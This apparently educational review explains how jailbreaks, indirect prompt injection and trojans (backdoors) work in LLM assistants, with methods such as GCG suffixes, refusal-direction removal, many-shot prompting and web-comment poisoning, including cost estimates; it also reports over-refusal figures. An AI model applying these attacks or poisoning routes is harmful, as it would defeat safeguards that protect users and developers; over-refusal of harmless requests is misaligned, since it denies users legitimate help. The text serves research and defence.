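# Jailbreaks and Trojans in Large Language Model Assistants

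## What are jailbreaks and trojans?

An AI assistant is a large language model that a developer has trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, sometimes with tools such as a web browser or an email account. A jailbreak is an input that gets an assistant to do something its developer tried to prevent, usually something the developer trained it to refuse. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is bad behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. An assistant that has a trojan or is vulnerable to jailbreaks can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave on inputs that the tests left out.

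Understanding either failure requires some knowledge of how developers build an assistant, because they mostly teach the model to refuse requests late in the process, after it has already learned many other things.

### How developers build an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs. Reasoning models generate long intermediate text the same way before they answer.

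Pretraining sets these probabilities. The developer feeds the model a huge corpus and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. The quantity to minimise, as Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write it, is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and xₜ for the token at position t. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and yields what developers call a base model. A base model continues text. Ask it how to pick a lock and it may answer, or it may add four more questions about locks, depending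 on what usually followed such a sentence in the corpus.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It generally begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but applies it to pairs of prompts and good responses. Preference training comes next. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates it with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. People compared pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict which reply they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of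 the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a "deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) replaces the reward model.

Refusal enters through the same machinery. In supervised fine-tuning the developer mixes harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the combined loss as

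L = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

where ℓ is the next-token loss on the response and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Raise α and the model refuses more readily, but it may also become less useful. Preference training can teach refusal too. For the model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers considered using refusals written by people as the preferred replies, then chose to have the model generate its own under a special system prompt (the instructions a developer places ahead of the conversation).

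Most of an assistant's caution seems to come from this stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models on the same tests. Prompts written in many languages to provoke harmful output succeeded 19.8 percent of the time against the base version of Llama 3.1 and 0.8 percent against the tuned one. But the base version of Qwen3.5 produced harmful output for only 1.5 percent of those prompts and refused more than a quarter of a set of harmless ones, so some refusal can be present before the developer's own post-training starts.

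A model can partly lose what it learns this way. In one experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety-related text, then received identical post-training. Both refused fewer harmful test prompts at the end of preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, with final refusal rates of 59.0 percent for the web version and 69.1 percent for the safety version. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles also reduced refusal, again less in the safety version. Refusal is therefore one learned tendency among many. The model keeps the knowledge and skills from pretraining, and safety measures are meant to restrict its behaviour to what *Jailbroken* (2023) calls a "safe" subset of them.

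Developers rarely rely on refusal alone. The product people use is a system built around one or more models, and it may include input and output filters, monitoring and account checks. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, including refusal training.

### An example of each

The word "jailbreak" comes from phones. Jailbreaking an iPhone means removing restrictions that the manufacturer built into its software. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts how users then applied the word to getting around the limits on chatbots.

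A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an assistant to do something it is supposed to refuse. For example, suppose a publisher's assistant must never reveal how the publisher's detective novels end. When a reader asks who killed the colonel, the assistant declines, but when the reader rephrases the question as a crossword clue, it supplies the name. The reader had no more access than any other customer, and the model's parameters did not change.

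Now suppose a contractor who helped prepare this assistant's training data secretly added examples that teach it to reveal spoilers when a user mentions the word "marmalade". The assistant reveals no spoilers during months of testing, because testers have no reason to mention marmalade. After release, the contractor mentions it and the assistant reveals the ending. The word is the trigger, revealing the spoiler is the payload (the behaviour that the trigger activates), and adding the examples to the training data is poisoning.

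The contractor's scheme depends on two conditions. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, as Vassilev and colleagues note in their definition, or ordinary customers will set it off by accident and expose the trojan. The model also has to perform about as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent, which Zhao and colleagues list among the requirements of a viable attack. If the trojan made the assistant noticeably worse at recommending novels, someone might investigate.

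A reader could also get a spoiler without a jailbreak or a trojan. If the publisher had released the model's parameters for anyone to download, alter and run (an open-weight model), the reader could retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as fine-tuning circumvention, separate from jailbreaks, which change only the input.

### Prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote a post insisting that they are different. The most important case is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party uses text to hijack an assistant working for an honest user. For example, a customer might ask the publisher's assistant to summarise a page of book reviews where a rival has hidden a line telling any assistant to recommend the rival's novel instead. If the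 assistant follows that line, the customer gets bad advice despite having done nothing wrong.

This can happen because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the text of the web page as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the format guarantees that the model will treat the page as material to read rather than instructions to follow. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

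| | Jailbreak | Trojan | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The user | Someone with a hand in the model's data, training or parameters | A third party whose text the assistant reads |
| When | After release | Before release, and again when the trigger appears | After release |
| Access needed | Permission to send prompts | Control over some training data or over the parameters | Control over a web page, email or document |
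| Who knows the activating input | Nobody, until an attacker finds it | The planter, from the start | The third party, who writes it |
| Who usually bears the harm | People outside the conversation | Whoever relies on the model | The user |

The categories overlap a little. A hidden instruction on a web page may push an assistant into something its safety policy forbids, which makes it a jailbreak as well. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), surveying attacks on assistants that use tools, count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, and leave out injections that merely redirect a permitted task. A trojan is planted before release but has no effect until somebody supplies the trigger. In the publisher's case the contractor both planted the trojan and supplied the trigger, though a planter could also choose a trigger that an unwitting customer will eventually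 type.

### Notation and measures

Write x for the whole input, including any system prompt and documents, and y for a complete response. The model assigns y a probability p(y | x), which is the product of its next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Let B(x) be the set of responses that the developer wants to rule out for input x. The chance of a prohibited response is then

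r(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in B(x).

A developer who tests the model estimates the average of r over a set of test inputs. For both jailbreaks and trojans, a failure is an input x* for which r(x*) is high even though this average is low. The average can be one in ten thousand while r(x*) is 0.99, provided that testing never included x* or anything much like it. For a jailbreak, x* is the reworded request, and for a trojan, it is any suitable request that carries the trigger. The argument that jailbreaks and trojans share a structure starts from the fact that both fit this formula.

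B(x) is hard to evaluate. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that researchers now commonly use another language model to decide what counts as harmful. Every measured success rate therefore depends on the person or model that judged the outputs.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. For a jailbreak, the attempts are harmful requests, and an attempt succeeds if the model complies unsafely. For a trojan, the attempts are test inputs that contain the trigger, and an attempt succeeds if the model carries out the payload. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used and how many tries were made. An attack that works on 2 percent of single tries has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰,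 or about 87 percent, of working at least once in 100 independent tries.

Its counterpart is the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard wrongly blocks or, for a tool that searches for trojans, the share of clean models that it flags. When the model itself refuses harmless inputs, researchers call the error over-refusal. A low attack success rate is easy to achieve if nobody counts these errors, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. On one of their test sets, Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, complied unsafely with 0.5 percent of harmful prompts translated from English and refused 45.1 percent of matched harmless ones. The second figure is probably too high, because the human experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels, but even after a generous correction, the model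 still refused many prompts needlessly.

Both rates also depend on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters and defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Customers of a commercial assistant normally have only black-box access, while anyone can get the parameters of an open-weight model. Researchers run white-box tests, which assume an unusually well-informed attacker, to learn how well a defence works in the worst case.

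### Before 2023

Jailbreaks and trojans come from two lines of research that are older than chat assistants. The first is about inputs that fool a trained model. Work on slipping spam past filters dates back at least to 2004, as Rando and colleagues recount, and in 2013 and 2014 researchers showed that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a neural network misclassify it. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Later work on language models found universal adversarial triggers, short strings that cause the same bad output whatever text surrounds them. Despite the name, nobody had planted these triggers in the models. The second line of research is about tampering with a model's training data, which is called poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.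 BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, showed that an image recognition network trained on poisoned pictures would label normal images correctly but mislabel any that contained a trigger, a small added pattern such as a white square.

The targets in this work were mostly classifiers, for which failure meant a wrong label. With chat assistants, attackers could seek harmful content instead. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) observes that a jailbreak aims at unsafe output rather than a mistake. The output may well be accurate, which is what makes it dangerous. Jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT circulated on social media from its release in late 2022, and by the following year researchers were studying them and adapting the older search methods to find new ones automatically. Researchers working on poisoning showed that someone who tampers with the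 human feedback used in preference training can plant a jailbreak backdoor, a trojan that, when triggered, makes the model comply with any harmful request. *Competition Report* (2024) documents a competition to find such backdoors in models that had gone through safety training.

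## Why does a model trained to refuse still give in to some prompts?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for jailbreaks. The first is that an assistant's training goals can conflict, and that its safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. The second is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response. The third is that refusal may depend on a simple internal signal that a prompt can suppress. The fourth is that a long prompt full of examples can shift a model's behaviour without retraining.

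All four explanations could be true at once, because they describe different parts of the process. The main disagreement is over whether a jailbroken model fails to detect that a request is harmful, or detects it and answers anyway.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. *Jailbroken*, the 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, calls this competing objectives. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's assistant who killed the colonel, and also asks it to begin with a cheerful promise to help. The promise is harmless, so training to follow instructions favours writing it. A refusal is then less likely, because the model learned in pretraining that people who promise to help seldom decline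 in the next sentence.

The researchers tested this idea on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 22 percent of them (seven requests) when told to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, compared with 6 percent when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25 percent, while the opposite instructions worked on none. The sample is small, but the comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions, not just the presence of extra text, caused the compliance.

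The other cause that *Jailbroken* identifies is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand inputs that its safety training never covered. The clearest test used a standard encoding that turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits. Encoded requests succeeded 34 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 38 percent against Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the same period. They succeeded only 3 percent of the time against the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because, unlike GPT-4, it usually could not read them.

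Combining these methods worked much better than using them separately. The best combination succeeded on 94 percent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude v1.3, and for every request at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 refused every request that relied on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against that method, but this did not protect it from the other methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, still explains jailbreaks by the same two causes. Its hypothesis is that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the model's safety training did not cover the combination.

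If this account is right, making models larger will not solve the problem. The training objective for InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, penalised the model for moving too far from its base version and rewarded it for continuing to predict ordinary text well, so it traded safety against those goals whatever the model's size. A larger model also has more skills for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

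Their evidence is indirect, though, because they could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained the models. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) add a third cause, lack of robustness, which means that safety training covered a kind of request but with so few examples that a small change to the input can undo the refusal. An outsider who sees only that an odd-looking prompt worked can't easily tell whether safety training included too few examples of that kind of request or none at all. Peláez-González and colleagues also write that the reasons safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks "remain insufficiently understood".

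### Refusal in the first few words

A model can also look safe because training has changed only how its responses begin. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's assistant who killed the colonel, and the assistant can begin with either "The", which leads into an answer, or "Sorry", which leads into a refusal. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
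| Probability of opening with "The" | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| Probability of naming the killer after "The" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of naming the killer | 0.63 | 0.0009 |

Safety training has cut the chance of a spoiler by a factor of 700, so a tester who asked a hundred times would probably never see one. But training changed only the first row, so if anything causes the response to start with "The", the chance of a spoiler returns to 0.9. Suppose training had also given the model a 50 percent chance of stopping at each of the next ten tokens. Forcing the opening would then produce the spoiler less than once in a thousand tries, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001.

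Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that real models resemble the table, and call the problem shallow safety alignment. They compared base models with their safety-trained versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

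where p is the safety-trained model's distribution for the next token and q is the base model's. In the invented example, D is about 1.2 at the first token and zero after it. For versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, open-weight models from Meta and Google, the researchers computed D at each position in harmful answers to 330 requests. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

They also showed how much the opening of a response matters by supplying it themselves. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When its responses started with a short refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. The safety-trained version almost never answered harmfully when asked directly, but when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time,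 and with 40 tokens, 57.0 percent.

Ordinary post-training does little to teach a model to stop once it has started a harmful answer. The example responses people write don't begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

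To test whether shallowness causes the weakness, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Supplying five tokens of a harmful answer then worked only 2.8 percent of the time, and supplying 40 worked 4.5 percent. On the same requests, the success rate of attacks that vary the settings for picking tokens, and so occasionally get an unlikely opening, fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent. The model scored nearly as well as before on a general test of usefulness. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the attacks succeeded less often.

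Shallow alignment helps explain why attacks that exploit competing objectives work. The cheerful promise in the earlier example gets the model past the few tokens where refusal is likely. Shallow alignment explains less about encoded requests, which the model may never have been likely to refuse.

A model can continue writing a harmful response even when its activations contain information that the response is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in the activations become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. These signs are clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much less clear at the tokens of the response itself.

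### Searching for a jailbreak automatically

If the opening of a response largely decides the rest, an attacker can turn the search for a jailbreak into an optimisation problem. Let x be a harmful request, s some text added to it, and t a compliant opening that restates the request. The attacker looks for the s that minimises

L(s) = −log P(t | x, s)

which is the next-token loss from pretraining, except that the attacker changes the input and leaves the parameters alone. Added text that raises the opening's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 cuts L from 6.9 to 0.69.

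An attacker has two reasons to aim for a compliant opening rather than a complete harmful answer. Thousands of different answers may satisfy the attacker, so insisting on one exact wording makes little sense. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas compliant openings for different requests are similar enough that one piece of added text may produce them all.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this kind of search work reliably against chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradients of an open-weight model, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the loss. It produces a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text added after the request. Earlier automatic methods had often failed because text is made of separate tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts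 as an image's pixels can.

The main test used a single suffix, optimised over 25 harmful requests, on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98 percent with Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with little safety training, and on 84 percent with Llama 2, which refuses more readily. The best earlier method matched it on Vicuna but reached only 35 percent on Llama 2. In a harder test, the aim was to make the model output an exact harmful string, with no readable request in the prompt. GCG succeeded on 88 percent of strings with Vicuna and 57 percent with Llama 2.

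Suffixes found on open-weight models also worked on commercial models whose parameters the researchers couldn't see, possibly because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The researchers tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and counted the request as a success if any of them worked.

| Model in 2023 | Request alone | At least one GCG suffix works |
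|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

A low loss does not guarantee a successful attack. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined because the suffixes had become too specialised, even though the loss on the open-weight models continued to improve. A model may also start with the desired opening and then refuse. When Qi and colleagues ran GCG against their more deeply trained Llama 2, its success rate on one set of requests fell from 65.6 to 19.0 percent. The drop supports their explanation of why GCG works, although 19 percent is still high for a model that refuses almost everything when asked directly.

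### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. At each token and layer, a language model computes a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that moving the point along a direction makes the concept more or less prominent in what the model writes.

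In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction for refusal in the activations of each of the 13 open-weight chat models they studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To find it, they started from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, these tests show that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for the models to refuse.

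Arditi and colleagues then checked how a GCG-style suffix affects this direction. They ran a small model, Qwen 1.8B, on 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with a random suffix, and with a suffix that worked as a jailbreak. The refusal direction was strongly present in the first two versions, but with the jailbreak suffix it was about as weak as for harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This connects a jailbreak to a specific internal change, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary.

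Their result also fits the idea that refusal happens early. They looked for the direction at the tokens between the request and the response, where the model computes its first word. If a prompt weakens the signal there, the model is more likely to begin by complying, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest that it will often continue.

Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and evidence of more than one refusal mechanism. Zhao and colleagues (not the group that wrote the backdoor survey) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

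*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of internal features that all refusals share, while other features shape the style of each kind. Arditi and colleagues may therefore have found only the shared core.

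Larger models could make refusal easier to tamper with in this way. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) found that abstract concepts form clear directions only in models with enough activations per token, roughly two to three thousand in its tests. Those tests covered positive and negative emotion, not refusal, so applying the finding to jailbreaks is partly an extrapolation.

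Because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, their internal signal of harm can help distinguish between the main explanations for jailbreaks. If an encoded request works because of mismatched generalisation, the signal should be weak, because safety training never linked that kind of input to harm. If a jailbreak works because of competing objectives or shallow alignment, the signal should be strong but fail to produce a refusal. Zhao and colleagues' result shows that the second pattern occurs. It doesn't rule out the first for other jailbreaks, and different methods probably succeed for different reasons. This matters for defence because a safeguard that monitors activations can catch a harmful request only if those activations contain some sign of harm.

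### Long prompts full of examples

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations, and then another English word, will usually translate it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that models can also learn misbehaviour this way. They filled a prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and put the real request at the end. Before 2023, most models could not accept prompts long enough for this. During that year, the maximum prompt length grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as ten million.

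In tests on Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. On a questionnaire designed to reveal malicious personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. The examples did not have to match the final request. Examples about discrimination alone failed to produce deceptive content, but examples from every harmful category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. The model seems to pick up a general pattern of compliance when the examples are varied enough.

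The effect follows a power law. If n is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful response is

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

where C sets the difficulty with a single example, α sets how quickly further examples help, and K is a floor. Take invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. One example gives a probability of e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 percent. Sixteen examples give e⁻², about 14 percent, and 256 give e^(−0.5), about 61 percent.

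In this formula, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised C, so short attacks failed, but neither reduced α. With the invented values, doubling C to 16 means an attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61 percent. The longer attack still works unless it exceeds the model's length limit. Training on many-shot attacks had the same result. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a higher α, meaning they learned faster from the examples.

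Anil and colleagues found similar power laws for harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful content. Removing the vulnerability might therefore weaken in-context learning that users want. Adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the success rate of one 205-example attack from 61 to 2 percent, but the researchers did not measure whether the warnings would make the model worse in normal use.

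Many-shot jailbreaking is hard to explain by the first words of the response alone, because the examples change the model's predictions for the whole response. It also combines well with other methods. Adding a competing-objectives attack to each example made harmful responses more likely at every prompt length tested. Adding a GCG suffix made them much more likely when the prompt had no examples, but helped much less when it had many, perhaps because the suffix worked only in a particular position.

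### Stronger models and safeguards

Much of this evidence comes from models that are two or three years old. Newer assistants refuse plain harmful requests more reliably, and developers often add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. But when Mia and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on two small open-weight models in 2026, they found that a model could refuse plain harmful requests well and still give in to jailbreaks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

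Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which could strengthen or weaken refusal. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, then the response. The difference between the trained and untrained models spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so refusal no longer depends on a few opening words. But Mia and colleagues describe an attack in which a long stretch of harmless reasoning weakens refusal. They add that tests of such attacks often cover only a few reasoning models, so it is too early to say whether reasoning makes assistants safer overall.

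Stronger safeguards have also led attackers to use more complicated jailbreaks, such as ciphers. Some researchers hoped that this complexity would limit the damage, because a model that has to decode a cipher might answer badly. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss and found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by as much as 91 percent. How often a jailbreak got past refusal was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost, and using a more capable model did not reduce the loss.

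Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about newer models. These Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions. They defined the loss as

loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

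so a fall from 80 to 72 percent counts as a 10 percent loss. The average loss was 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6 with its reasoning effort set to the maximum. Much of the difference came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This is the pattern that *Jailbroken* had predicted in 2023, when it suggested that future models might follow instructions in ciphers that defeated GPT-4.

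The two studies differ in method as well as in the age of their models. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might, which lowers the measured loss. They also tested many ciphers, which favour models that decode well. By their account, the largest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks that use another language model to rephrase the request, and rephrasing can change the question. The newer result is probably the better guide to what a skilled attacker could get from a strong model, at least for ciphers.

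Jailbreaks still reduce performance somewhat on harder tasks. Averaged over the five models, the loss was 21.8 percent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent on average. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so an attacker could not simply choose the one that reduces performance least.

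But one automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past the classifiers on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce accuracy any more than the others. The study covers one family of models and assumes that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers arguing that a model is safe to release no longer assume that a jailbreak will make it less capable.

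## How does a trojan get into an assistant?

Jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that developers leave in a model by accident, but planting a trojan requires some control over the model's training data or parameters. An attacker could get that control at several points, because developers collect text from the web, obtain example conversations from contractors, pay people to compare replies, and often start from a model that another organisation published.

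| Route | What the attacker has to control | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Some of the pages that developers collect for pretraining | Anyone who can post on the web |
| Instruction data | Some of the example prompts and responses | A contractor, or a contributor to a shared dataset |
| Human feedback | Some of the comparisons between replies | Someone hired to make them |
| Fine-tuning service | The examples that a customer uploads | The customer, or whoever supplied the customer's data |
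| Downloaded model | The parameters | Whoever publishes the model, or an insider at the developer |

A trojan consists only of parameter values, like everything else the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that this makes it different from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for.

### Why a few poisoned examples can be enough

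Suppose the publisher trains its assistant on 100,000 conversations in which a reader asks how a novel ends. In 99,750 of them the assistant declines. In the other 250, which the contractor added, the reader mentions marmalade and the assistant reveals the ending. A model that ignores the word can do no better than give a spoiler a probability of 0.25 percent every time. If each response counts as a single choice, its total loss is

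250 × (−log 0.0025) + 99,750 × (−log 0.9975) ≈ 1,750

A model that reveals the ending only after "marmalade" can bring this loss close to zero. Training therefore favours the conditional behaviour, even though only one conversation in 400 is poisoned. Revealing endings without the trigger would raise the loss on the clean conversations, so training also favours leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged.

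Adding clean data does not remove this incentive, because the clean conversations never mention marmalade and so don't correct the model's response to it. With a million conversations and the same 250 poisoned ones, ignoring the word adds about 2,320 to the total training loss. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because it shows what training rewards and not how fast a model learns it.

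Adding clean data to the training set can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

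Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean examples contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In a simple regression model of this, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

S = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

where m is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give S = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

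The formula is a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean ones. The experiments used only two small language models and an image classifier. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could find nothing wrong with it.

### Web text

To poison pretraining data, an attacker only has to put text where developers will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a training corpus. They simulated the attack on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4 percent of the pages had comments. Of those pages, 71.9 percent still contained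 the planted comment after software had extracted the plain text, and 5.5 percent of the remainder passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that a page carries the comment into the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. That sounds small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in one modern corpus. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Planting text in online adverts would not work, because the adverts' content doesn't appear in the text that developers extract. These figures depend on one publicly documented set of filters, and commercial developers may use different ones.

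The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, larger models seemed harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

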